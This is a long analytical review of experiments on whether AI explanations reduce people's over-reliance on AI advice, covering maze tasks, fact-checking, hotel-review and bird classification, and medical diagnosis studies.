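Suppose a right answer to a maze puzzle earns 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and anyone who solves the maze or checks the AI's route is always right. Checking then earns an extra 10 cents on average. If solving an easy maze feels like 2 cents' worth of effort, people will solve it and catch the AI's mistakes with or without an explanation. If a hard maze feels like 25 cents' worth, people who see only the AI's suggestion will accept it. A highlighted route that takes 4 cents' worth of effort to follow makes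 checking worthwhile, but if the explanation is confusing and takes 20 cents' worth, people will still accept the suggestion. If the reward drops to 10 cents, checking earns an extra 2 cents on average, and even the highlighted route is not worth following.

Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance more when tasks are hard and when the explanations are easy to understand. Over-reliance should also fall as the reward rises. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study consistent with this view, in which clinicians had no time to go through feature-based explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

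### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions on 731 people. Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to people's 83.5% accuracy in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route. When the suggestion was wrong, the route always ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the error. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Participants got feedback only during practice.

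The table gives the main results. A positive difference means people accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions in the first condition than in the second. Where the 95% interval includes zero, the data do not establish a difference.

| Study | Mazes | First condition | Second condition | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium, then easy | Medium, suggestion only | Easy, suggestion only | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
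| 1 | Easy | Suggestion only | Highlighted route | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | Medium | Suggestion only | Highlighted route | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | Hard | Suggestion only | Highlighted route | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | Medium | Written route | Highlighted route | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2 | Hard | Written route | Highlighted route | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 4 | Hard | 1-cent bonus | 50-cent bonus | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
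| 4 | Hard | Suggestion only | Highlighted route | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

If these estimates are in log-odds, as their size suggests, a difference of 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high without the route.

Study 1 compared the AI's suggestion alone with the suggestion plus a highlighted route. Half of the 340 participants did easy and medium mazes, and the other half did only hard ones. The route made no measurable difference to over-reliance on easy mazes, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted, or on medium mazes, where they had predicted a reduction. (One caption in the paper mistakenly reports a reduction for easier tasks.) On hard mazes the route reduced over-reliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy. The AI was right four times out of five, so if the route had only made people more suspicious of every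 suggestion, they would have rejected many more right answers than wrong ones, and their accuracy would have fallen.

In Study 2, another 170 people saw the route written out in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than the 170 people in Study 1 who had seen highlighted routes. But they did not accept measurably more than people who had seen only the suggestion, which is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people more trusting. The comparison is weaker than the one in Study 1, though, because the researchers recruited the new group separately instead of assigning people to the two kinds of route at random.

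Study 3 explored how far over-reliance on hard mazes could fall. For 16 new participants, the route stopped at the wall it would have crossed, and for another 15, it turned blue beyond the wall. With the groups from the earlier studies, the comparison covered 286 people. None of the 15 people who saw the blue routes accepted a wrong suggestion. But that is a small sample, and software that can detect a route crossing a wall could withhold the suggestion.

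In Study 4, 114 people did hard mazes, half of them with highlighted routes. Everyone earned 1 cent per right answer in one part of the session and 50 cents in the other. Both the larger bonus and the highlighted routes reduced over-reliance. The effect of the highlighted routes repeats the main finding of Study 1 with new participants.

Study 5 measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They chose repeatedly between a maze with only the suggestion, for 100 credits, and one with an explanation, for fewer credits. Each choice adjusted the next offer, moving it toward the point where the person found the two options equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents, but the choices show that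 people notice how much work an explanation saves them.

The maze task differs from image and text classification. Participants look at a picture but don't have to recognize what kind of thing it shows, and the route contains everything they need to judge the answer. By contrast, a heat map on a photograph of a bird may mark regions that have little to do with why the bird belongs to that species. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not apply to such explanations. They also used flawless explanations, which real systems do not provide.

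### When an explanation can settle the answer

Fok and Weld make a stricter claim, that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They compare mazes to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by going through the links once. Similarly, when an AI highlights a route through a maze, a person can quickly check it without having to search for one.

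Such a check can make even a poor AI useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time alone. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let the person tell exactly when it is right. If the person accepts those answers and sorts the other images alone, they are right 82% of the time.

Even in a maze, a valid route proves that an exit is reachable, but a route through a wall does not prove that it is unreachable, because there may be another route. A small change to the question can also stop an explanation from helping. If the task were to find the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect that a route to the suggested exit would not help, since another exit might be closer. Routes to all three exits would help.

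Highlighted words sometimes allow this kind of check. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, the AI can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can then verify the answer by reading that sentence. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that praises the special effects and then calls the film terrible. An AI that labels the review positive can highlight the praise, and every highlighted phrase will be a fair reason for the label. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the rest of the review, which takes as much work as judging it without help.

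The hotel task is even less suited to checking, because no word in a review proves whether its writer stayed at the hotel. Highlighting may lower k, the effort of checking, but it does little to raise q, the chance of being right after checking. People working alone do barely better than chance on this task. Unless highlighting raises their accuracy above the classifier's 86%, their best choice in ordinary use is to accept every suggestion, however large the reward.

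Feature-based explanations can still expose a gross error. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are uncommon, because AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. An AI can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and its explanation may then lead the person to reject that answer. Even when the doctor is right to distrust the AI's diagnosis, the doctor still has to work out the correct one.

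To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier research and classify each by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and all five showed complementary performance. These were the maze experiments, two experiments on trivia or factual questions, and two in which people answered multiple-choice questions with explanations they could explore interactively. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not show complementary performance. The remaining three did, but people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing.

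This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. They also classified each explanation as either allowing verification or not, though they describe this as a matter of degree. The five successful experiments differ from the others in ways besides verifiability, and none involved sorting images or texts into fixed categories. An explanation could also reduce over-reliance without producing complementary performance, which is a stricter standard.

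### What leads people to overrule an AI

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while classifying cases. Half used a table of personal details to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other half read short biographies and chose the person's profession from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The AI was right on 10 of the 16.

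For eight cases, LIME showed which details or words counted most in the AI's prediction. For the other eight, participants saw the two most similar cases in the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. Some participants overruled the AI because they had a strong feeling about the answer, like a person who knew that truck drivers can earn good money. Others did so because they saw that the explanation gave weight to the wrong things, or because they noticed signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case.

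Participants working alone were right on about 61% of the income cases and 60% of the biographies. The table shows their accuracy with the AI and, for the cases where the AI was wrong, how often they were right before and after seeing its advice. The last column gives RSR, calculated by pooling the cases of all participants.

| Task and explanation | Accuracy with AI | Right on AI's errors, alone | Right on AI's errors, with AI | RSR |
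|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, feature-based | 60.6% | 14 of 39 | 7 of 39 | 43% |
| Income, example-based | 71.1% | 18 of 39 | 15 of 39 | 50% |
| Biographies, feature-based | 64.4% | 17 of 39 | 9 of 39 | 41% |
| Biographies, example-based | 71.2% | 20 of 39 | 19 of 39 | 75% |

When the AI was wrong, participants with feature-based explanations abandoned about half of the correct answers they had given alone. With example-based explanations, they kept most of them, and they were more accurate overall than the AI, which was right 62.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues warn that these figures are exploratory. Each task had only 13 participants, and no one saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The study can therefore compare the two kinds of explanation, but it cannot show that feature-based explanations caused more over-reliance than a prediction alone would have.

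Participants' comments help explain the difference. Highlighted words drew attention away from the biography, and one participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue". People who were unsure often studied the feature-based explanation closely and deferred to the AI if they found nothing clearly wrong. They made the effort to check, but the explanation gave them little to check against. This fits Fok and Weld's argument better than an account based only on effort.

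The examples were more useful because they showed participants how the AI had done on similar cases. When the AI's prediction was wrong and it had also been wrong on both examples, participants reached the right answer in 20 of 23 cases. For its other errors, they did so in only 14 of 55. The AI was never wrong on both examples when its current prediction was right, so errors on both were a reliable warning.

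This result counts against the claim that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's answer. Two similar biographies do not prove a third person's occupation, and participants who copied the examples' correct answers would have scored only 60% on the biographies and 63% on income, well below the actual scores. Evidence that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case can apparently improve decisions even when it doesn't show which answer is correct in a particular case. But the examples' correct answers also gave participants new information about the task, which an explanation of the AI's reasoning alone would not contain.

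### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

If people don't check because it is inconvenient, easy access to the evidence should get them to look. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a linked source. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with the AI's verdict of true or false and a score for its certainty. They could click to open two boxes showing the documents the AI had used. The AI was right on four claims and wrong on four.

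One group read an explanation that only restated the verdict and score. A second group read reasons for the verdict that quoted the documents, and a third read which parts of the documents had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
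|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Sources of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Only three of the 208 participants opened no documents. The study materials, reproduced in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), include a wrong verdict that the documents could help participants catch. The AI judged, with 73% certainty, that it was true that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. One of its own documents included the words "Yes, but not all tea bags", which are enough to refute the claim.

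The explanations made little difference to over-reliance. Sun, a co-author of the fact-checking study, reports that a direct test found no significant difference between the groups in the share of wrong verdicts people used. The figures also give a d′ of about 1 for each group, so people with explanations were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. A modest effect is still possible. People who read reasons for the verdict used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often than people without an explanation, with a margin of error of about eight points in a rough calculation that treats all the judgments as independent.

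Participants who had explanations were much less likely to open both documents, apparently because the explanation and one document often seemed enough. According to Warren and colleagues, some participants caught errors by noticing that the explanation did not match the evidence. They reported using the evidence more often than any other source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong.

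Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment does not show that access reduced over-reliance. Sun reports that people followed the AI on 50% of the claims where they said they had used the evidence and 64% of those where they had not. But people chose when to use the evidence, perhaps mainly when they already doubted the verdict. The figures also combine right and wrong verdicts.

The design probably encouraged checking too. In a pilot test, people were so absorbed in the documents that they paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers asked whether to use the AI's verdict instead of whether each claim was true. The alternative, "Do more research," was easy to choose because it required neither a different answer nor any actual research. In the hotel task, by contrast, anyone who rejects the AI's answer has to choose the other one.

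### Whether classification tasks bear the account out

These classification studies support the general idea that people use information that helps them check, especially if it is easy to reach. They do not show the main effect found with the hard mazes, where adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion made checking easier and reduced over-reliance. Chen and colleagues had no group that saw a suggestion without an explanation. Warren and colleagues did, but explanations made no measurable difference in their study. The cost-benefit account can explain that null result, because checking was already easy without an explanation. It could have explained a reduction in over-reliance equally well, because the explanations pointed people to the relevant passages.

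The account is hard to refute if researchers estimate the effort involved only after seeing the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit on product reviews because the task was too easy, and none on law-school questions because the explanations were too complicated. They also suggest that their own unexpected result on medium mazes arose because those mazes were not hard enough. These suggestions may all be true, but none is based on a separate measurement of effort.

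Fok and Weld's judgments about what people can verify have a similar problem. They classify the explanations for Bansal and colleagues' law-school questions as ones that don't let people verify the AI's answers. But in the later law-school experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a language model's explanations helped people catch the AI's errors. Either people can check such explanations against the question after all, or explanations can help in some other way.

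A rise in over-reliance is harder for the cost-benefit account to explain. In its formulas, an explanation can make checking easier or more accurate, but it doesn't change the value of accepting. It can therefore reduce over-reliance or leave it unchanged, but not increase it. However, Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised agreement with wrong answers, and exploratory results from Marusich and colleagues suggest a similar effect.

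This account is consistent with a rise in over-reliance if explanations also increase a, the accuracy that people expect from the AI. The heuristic account proposes such an increase, so the two views are compatible. An explanation can make the AI look more competent and also make its errors easier to find, and whether over-reliance rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger. Vasconcelos and colleagues limited the first effect by always calling the system "the AI" and its answers "suggestions", to avoid raising trust in it, and by letting participants see it make mistakes during practice. In experiments where people know little about the AI's accuracy, the explanation may shape their estimate of it, and a written route might not be as harmless as it was in Study 2.

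A stronger test on pictures or texts would measure how easy checking is before measuring reliance. Researchers could require one group to check every suggestion, with or without the explanation, and record how long checking takes and how many errors people find. They could then give the same items to a second group that is free to skip the check. If the explanation clearly helped the first group find errors with less effort but did not reduce over-reliance in the second, that would count against the cost-benefit account. If it neither saved effort nor helped the first group find errors, but over-reliance still fell in the second, the explanation would have to be reducing over-reliance in some way other than making checking easier.

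## The view that the effect depends on the type of task

The heuristic and cost-benefit accounts describe how people treat explanations in general. A third view is that the effect of explanations depends on the task. Highlighting might help people who judge hotel reviews but hinder people who name birds or read medical scans. If so, experiments on different tasks would disagree even if each was sound. Casolin and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, when they compared their bird experiment with two papers from 2023. One was the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, and the other was the reanalysis of four medical studies in which Cabitza and colleagues applied their dominance framework.

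### More right advice accepted on hotel reviews

In the hotel experiment, 100 people saw only the AI's prediction, and another 99 also saw the words LIME highlighted. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave feedback only on the two practice reviews. Participants earned 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for each correct answer.

| Measure | Prediction only | With highlighted words |
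|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

RAIR, the share of their own errors that people corrected when the AI was right, was 9.3 points higher with highlighting, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.05). In a second analysis, which also modelled trust and confidence, the effect met only a looser 10% threshold. RSR, the share of right answers that people kept when the AI was wrong, was 2.4 points lower with highlighting, which could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Advice raised accuracy in the group with highlighting and lowered it in the other group, and the difference between those changes was significant. But people with the AI's help were not significantly more accurate than people alone.

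Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting reduced under-reliance. They argue that participants had not simply become more willing to follow the AI, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly. They interpret the high RSR in the group without highlighting as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

The figures don't support that reading very well. In a binary task, anyone who gives up a right answer must switch to the wrong one, so an RSR of 71.9% means that people who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer 28.1% of the time. Without highlighting, people who disagreed with the AI were reluctant to switch, and they did so about equally often whether it was right (29.6%) or wrong (28.1%). With highlighting, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%. That gap is about 7 points wider, but the margin of error on the increase, roughly calculated from the published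 test statistics, is about 12 points either way. Highlighting may have helped people tell right advice from wrong, or only made them a little more willing to switch.

Schemmer and colleagues suggest that highlighting taught people something about the task, so that they learned from the AI more than they judged it. They give the example of a child who has seen only big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. The AI answers "dog" and highlights part of the picture. The child notices that the animal has a dog's face and learns that dogs can be small.

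Their other measurements fit this idea better than they fit the heuristic account. Highlighting did not raise trust in the AI, which averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale with highlighting and 4.45 without. It did raise the confidence people gained after seeing the advice, and people who gained more confidence had a higher RAIR. (The paper's table of results swaps the two confidence figures, but the statistical tests match the text.) Trust still mattered for reliance, since people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. The researchers did not measure learning, which would have required testing people afterwards on new reviews without the AI.

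A pretest by the same team showed signs that highlighting lowered RSR, but the larger experiment did not confirm them. Schemmer and colleagues also warn that answering first may have made people reluctant to change their initial judgments, which could explain why RAIR was so low in both groups.

### More automation bias among doctors

The medical studies seemed to show the opposite. Casolin and colleagues report that Cabitza and colleagues' reanalysis found more automation bias when the AI's advice came with explanations. Automation bias was measured as the odds ratio for giving up a correct answer to follow wrong advice. The evidence on whether explanations changed people's acceptance of correct advice was mixed, and Casolin and colleagues call the reduction negligible.

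The two papers suggest that explanations helped people use good advice on hotel reviews without making them more likely to be misled by bad advice. In medicine, explanations appear to have made doctors more likely to be misled by bad advice, with no improvement in their use of good advice.

### The bird experiment

Casolin and colleagues compared styles of explanation on one task with one set of measures. Their 274 participants included 133 psychology students, 95 crowd workers and 46 people recruited in person at the researchers' university. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw only the AI's suggestion. A second also saw the photograph with SHAP highlighting, a third saw two similar photographs from the training data, and a fourth saw those two photographs with SHAP highlighting.

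Everyone judged the same 12 photographs in random order. Some showed the bird clearly. In others, the bird's position hid some of its features, or the image was pixelated or badly lit.

| What people saw | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| Feature highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| Similar examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 58.1% | 65.4% |
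| Highlighted examples | 50.4% | 72.7% | 57.8% | 63.4% |

The four groups differed significantly on both RAIR and RSR. To find out where the differences lay, the researchers compared groups after seeing the data, with a statistical correction that allows for this. They combined the two groups that saw examples, and four comparisons were significant:

| Measure | Groups with examples compared with | Difference in points | Interval |
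|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | Feature highlighting | +16.6 | 0.3 to 32.9 (99%) |
| RAIR | Both groups without examples | +12.6 | 1.5 to 23.7 (95%) |
| RSR | Suggestion only | −12.8 | −24.6 to −1.0 (95%) |
| RSR | Both groups without examples | −10.3 | −19.8 to −0.8 (95%) |

Examples therefore increased over-reliance compared with the suggestion alone. With feature highlighting, RAIR was 8 points lower than with the suggestion alone and RSR differed by 5 points, but neither difference was significant. The data also do not show that highlighted examples worked differently from plain ones.

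In a second part of the experiment, the same participants saw four new photographs and guessed which species the AI would suggest. The three explanation groups could use the explanation when guessing. When the AI was wrong and both examples came from the species it suggested, people who saw examples guessed its suggestion correctly 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only feature highlighting. Although examples helped people predict these errors, people who saw examples in the main experiment gave up more of their own right answers.

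Casolin and colleagues conclude that good examples can mislead people. The software picks photographs that the network represents much like the bird in question, so two photographs of the wrong species can make the wrong name look plausible. The researchers also doubt whether their guessing test measures understanding, since a person can predict what the AI will suggest without knowing why.

Average accuracy rose after advice in all four groups and ended above the AI's 58%, so each group as a whole achieved complementary performance. The results were weaker when the researchers divided participants by how well they did alone. People who started below the AI's accuracy improved but did not significantly surpass it. Those who started at or above it stayed ahead of it, but among them only those who saw no explanation improved on their own first answers, and the evidence for that improvement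 is weak.

### The proposed reconciliation

Casolin and colleagues found an 8-point drop in RAIR. They note that it was not significant and that it agrees with the negligible reduction in the medical studies, whereas Schemmer and colleagues had found an increase. To reconcile these results, Casolin and colleagues point out that the medical studies "featured multiclass image classification tasks similar to ours", while the hotel experiment used binary text classification. They suggest that there may be "different effects of explanation style across task modalities and domain magnitude", and call for further research. Modality means the form of the item, such as picture or text, and domain magnitude appears to mean the number of possible answers.

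They did not test this suggestion. All their participants did the same bird task, so they could not compare pictures with texts, or tasks with few possible answers with tasks that have many. They also don't explain why either difference should change the effect of highlighting. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that people learn from what the AI highlights, and attribute part of the rise in RAIR to increased confidence. Neither process obviously depends on text or on having only two answers. For example, the child who mistakes a dog for a rat is classifying a picture and could have guessed many other animals.

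The contrast that led to the suggestion also concerns under-reliance. RAIR counts only cases in which the AI is right, so it does not measure whether people accept wrong answers. RSR is the relevant measure for over-reliance, and the hotel and bird experiments hardly differ on it.

The next table shows the effect of feature highlighting in each experiment, compared with showing only the AI's answer. The 95% intervals are rough calculations from the published averages and test statistics, without correction for multiple comparisons.

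| Effect of highlighting | Hotel reviews | Birds | Gap between the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in RAIR | +9.3 (0 to +18.6) | −8.0 (−19.5 to +3.5) | 17.3 (2.5 to 32.1) |
| Change in RSR | −2.4 (−10.2 to +5.4) | −5.1 (−13.1 to +2.9) | 2.7 (−8.5 to 13.9) |

The two effects on RAIR may really differ. Neither is well established on its own, but they point in opposite directions, and the interval for the difference between them excludes zero. That interval somewhat overstates the evidence, because Casolin and colleagues picked out these two results after noticing that they conflicted.

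Highlighting was associated with slightly more over-reliance, as measured by RSR, in both experiments. On average, RSR fell by about 4 points, with an interval from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 2. The results therefore give no sign that over-reliance needs different accounts for reviews and birds. The apparent conflict on over-reliance comes from the medical studies, where automation bias was higher with explanations.

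### Whether the medical studies fit the description

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Cabitza's group, describes four medical studies in more detail. It applies a larger set of measures to decisions by doctors who answered first, saw the AI's support and then answered again. These may not be exactly the four studies in the 2023 paper, since the cited report on the endoscopy study dates from 2025, although the group had published work on the other three by 2023.

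| Study | What doctors looked at | What they decided | Doctors and cases | AI right on | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | MRI scans | Whether a lesion was present | 12 radiologists, 120 scans | 80% | Grad-CAM heat map, on half the scans |
| Heart | ECG traces | A diagnosis | 21 doctors and other medical professionals, 20 traces | 70% | Written reasons |
| Spine | X-rays | Whether there was a fracture | 7 orthopaedists, 12 X-rays | 78% | Heat map |
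| Digestive tract | Endoscopy videos | Whether a lesion was present, or how severe colitis was | 274 specialists and trainees, up to 90 clips | 80% | Arrows and circles on the video |

"Multiclass image classification" describes few of these tasks. In the knee and spine studies, participants looked at images but answered a yes-or-no question. In the endoscopy study, they watched videos of 15 to 20 seconds. They answered a yes-or-no question for two-thirds of the clips and scored the rest on a severity scale. The scale has more than two possible answers, but they are ordered, unlike a set of bird species. Only the ECG study had participants name what they saw, as in the bird task, though an ECG trace may not count as an image.

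Two of the studies also cannot show what explanations added. In the spine study, doctors saw the AI's diagnosis and the heat map together. In the endoscopy study, the AI used arrows and circles to indicate lesions. Neither study had a condition in which doctors saw the advice without these markings, so only the knee and ECG studies allow a comparison of advice with and without explanations.

### Knee scans with and without heat maps

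The knee study is the medical study most similar to the highlighting experiments on reviews and birds. The radiologists were right on 79% of the scans when working alone, about as often as the AI. They saw only the AI's diagnosis for 60 scans, and both the diagnosis and a heat map for the other 60.

Campagner and colleagues report separate results for specialists and sub-specialists, who were more accurate. The second ratio in the table compares how often radiologists kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they switched to the correct answer. Higher values are worse for both ratios, and brackets show 95% intervals.

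| Radiologists | Support | Automation bias | Ignoring right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Diagnosis only | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.31) | 3.54 (1.78 to 7.04) |
| Specialists | With heat map | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.49) | 4.19 (2.19 to 8.05) |
| Sub-specialists | Diagnosis only | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.16) | 6.40 (3.28 to 12.48) |
| Sub-specialists | With heat map | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.18) | 8.66 (4.83 to 15.52) |

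Automation bias was higher with heat maps in both groups, as Cabitza and colleagues' earlier finding would suggest, but the intervals overlap widely. In a rough calculation that combines the two groups, automation bias with heat maps was 1.8 times its level without them, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.6. All four automation bias values are far below 1, so with or without heat maps, these radiologists kept right answers much more often than they gave them up. Their main failing was ignoring right advice.

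Heat maps did not correct the tendency to ignore right advice. The ratio for this was about 1.3 times as high with heat maps (interval 0.7 to 2.4). The direction matches the bird experiment, where highlighting was associated with lower RAIR and RSR, but the data cannot rule out no effect in either case.

If these small differences were real, they would count against the number of possible answers as the explanation. The knee task was binary, like the hotel task, yet people seem to have accepted correct advice less often when it came with highlighting, as they did in the bird task. The difference between images and text would remain a possible cause. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, but it shows that one part of the proposed reconciliation could hold without the other.

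When the least confident radiologists saw only the diagnosis, every change they made to an answer was an improvement. When they also saw heat maps, they made twice as many changes for the worse as for the better. But the estimate of automation bias for this group with heat maps rests on very few cases, and its interval runs from 0.07 to 4.68.

In the knee study, the heat maps came with half of the cases, so differences between the two halves may have affected the results. If the scans with heat maps were harder, or if the AI's errors on them were easier to accept, the radiologists would have done worse on them even without the heat maps. The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the automation bias for the whole study as 0.02, lower than the value for any of the four combinations in the table. An overall value calculated from the same decisions in the same way should fall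 between the lowest and highest of those four values.

For most groups of radiologists, Campagner and colleagues recommend either AI advice with heat maps or no AI at all. They base this on a measure that compares people's reliance with what chance would produce. By that measure, reliance was worse than chance with or without heat maps, but slightly less so with them. The same heat maps were associated with higher automation bias, so the verdict on explanations depends heavily on the measure used.

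### Heart traces with written reasons

The ECG study is the only one of the four that resembles the bird task and allows a comparison with advice alone. Participants diagnosed each trace, saw the AI's diagnosis, answered again, then read a written explanation and gave a final answer. Before seeing the AI's diagnosis, they were right on 56% of the traces. The researchers told them that the AI had generated the explanations, but a cardiologist had written them and had deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant.

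Novices and people who did poorly alone changed their answers in about a quarter of cases when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, always to agree with it. With written explanations, changes occurred in well under one case in ten. Campagner and colleagues found no significant automation bias in any group that read explanations, but could not rule it out among novices and weaker participants who saw only the diagnosis. These results do not suggest that explanations increased over-reliance.

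It is not good evidence that explanations reduced over-reliance either. Participants always saw the AI's diagnosis first and had a chance to change their answers before they read the explanation. Anyone persuaded by the diagnosis alone would already have switched, which left fewer answers for the explanation to change. After reading the explanations, novices and weaker participants agreed with the AI more often, and a smaller share of the answers on which they agreed with it were wrong.

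The ECG study also used natural-language explanations, so it provides no evidence about feature highlighting. Unlike the four studies, the bird experiment compared feature highlighting with advice alone on a multiclass image task, and it found no significant effect.

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that the task matters for AI support more broadly. It compares ways of bringing an AI into a diagnosis in the same four medical areas. In the usual arrangement, the doctor sees the AI's advice along with the case. In an alternative, the first doctor never sees the advice, and if the AI disagrees with that doctor, a second doctor gives an opinion and the majority decides.

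The alternative was the most accurate arrangement for knee scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), while the usual arrangement was best only for ECGs (82%). Unlike most of the other tasks, the ECG task required a diagnosis instead of a yes or no, but it also had the least accurate AI. The arrangements differed in when and to whom the AI gives advice, so comparing them cannot show that explanations work differently on ECGs.

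### What else differed between the papers

The three papers would not isolate the effect of the task even if the medical tasks had all been multiclass, because their experiments also differed in many other ways. The table compares the three studies that tested feature highlighting.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds | Knee scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Crowd workers | Crowd workers, students and others at a university | Radiologists |
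| Accuracy alone | 55% | 59% | 79% |
| AI right on | 50% of items | 58% of items | 80% of items |
| Method of highlighting | LIME | SHAP | Grad-CAM |
| Help with the task | Two practice reviews with feedback | Reference pictures | Professional training |
| Who saw highlighting | One of two groups | One of four groups, apart from the highlighted examples | Everyone, on half the scans |
| Main measures | RAIR and RSR | RAIR and RSR, averaged over participants | Odds ratios |

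Several of these differences could explain the contrast in RAIR even if the form of the item and the number of answers had no effect. People's knowledge of the task is a good candidate. Participants who judged hotel reviews did little better than chance, so highlighted words might have given them clues they lacked. Those who named birds could compare the photograph with a reference picture of each species, so a heat map may have added little. If so, highlighting should also raise RAIR on bird photographs when people have no reference pictures, and stop raising it on reviews when people are thoroughly trained.

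The highlighting also gave people different information. In the hotel experiment, colours showed which words pointed to "fake" and which to "genuine", so someone who had judged a review wrongly could see evidence for the other answer. SHAP highlighting on a photograph marks pixels, which can draw attention to a wing or a beak, but the person still has to work out what about the wing or beak matters. This difference would remain even if the image task with SHAP and the text task with LIME were both binary.

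Participants also had different information about the AI. Casolin and colleagues told theirs that its accuracy was similar to an average person's, whereas Schemmer and colleagues described the AI in general terms but said nothing about its performance. Bird participants who thought themselves better than average therefore had a reason to keep their own answers, and their RSR was indeed high in every group. The incentives differed too, as everyone in the hotel experiment earned a bonus for right answers, but only the crowd workers did in the bird experiment.

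The measures also make the comparison less exact. Schemmer and colleagues define RAIR and RSR over pooled cases, although their tests appear to compare participants' individual scores. In the bird experiment, scoring people with no eligible cases as 50% can shrink the differences between groups. This could hide part of any effect of highlighting, but it could not by itself turn a rise in RAIR into a fall.

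## Whether the number of possible answers matters

Casolin and colleagues suggested that highlighting might work differently when a task has many possible answers, but they did not say why. Simple arithmetic, which is not in their paper, gives a partial explanation. The number of possible answers changes what a person gains by rejecting the AI's suggestion. It also changes how much over-reliance an experiment records, even when people behave the same way.

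### What a person gains by rejecting the AI

Someone who suspects that the AI is wrong about a hotel review has only one other answer to give, and if the suspicion is correct, that answer is right. Someone who suspects that the AI has named the wrong bird still has to choose among all the other species. If there are K possible answers, and the person knows only that the AI is wrong and guesses evenly among the rest, then:

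Chance of being right after rejecting a wrong answer = 1 / (K − 1)

The chance is 100% with two possible answers, 25% with five and 14% with eight.

When there are more than two possible answers, it can be sensible to accept one that is probably wrong. Let K be the number of possible answers and a the chance that the AI is right. A person who accepts the AI's answer is right with probability a, and a person who rejects it and guesses at random among the others is right with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1). Accepting is better whenever a is greater than 1/K. In a binary task, people should therefore reject a suggestion as soon as they think it is more likely wrong than right. In a task with five bird species, someone who thinks the AI is 70% likely to be wrong, but has no idea what the bird is, should still accept. They will be right 30% of the time, compared with 17.5% if they reject the suggestion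 and guess. Yet whenever the AI is wrong, the usual definition counts their acceptance as over-reliance.

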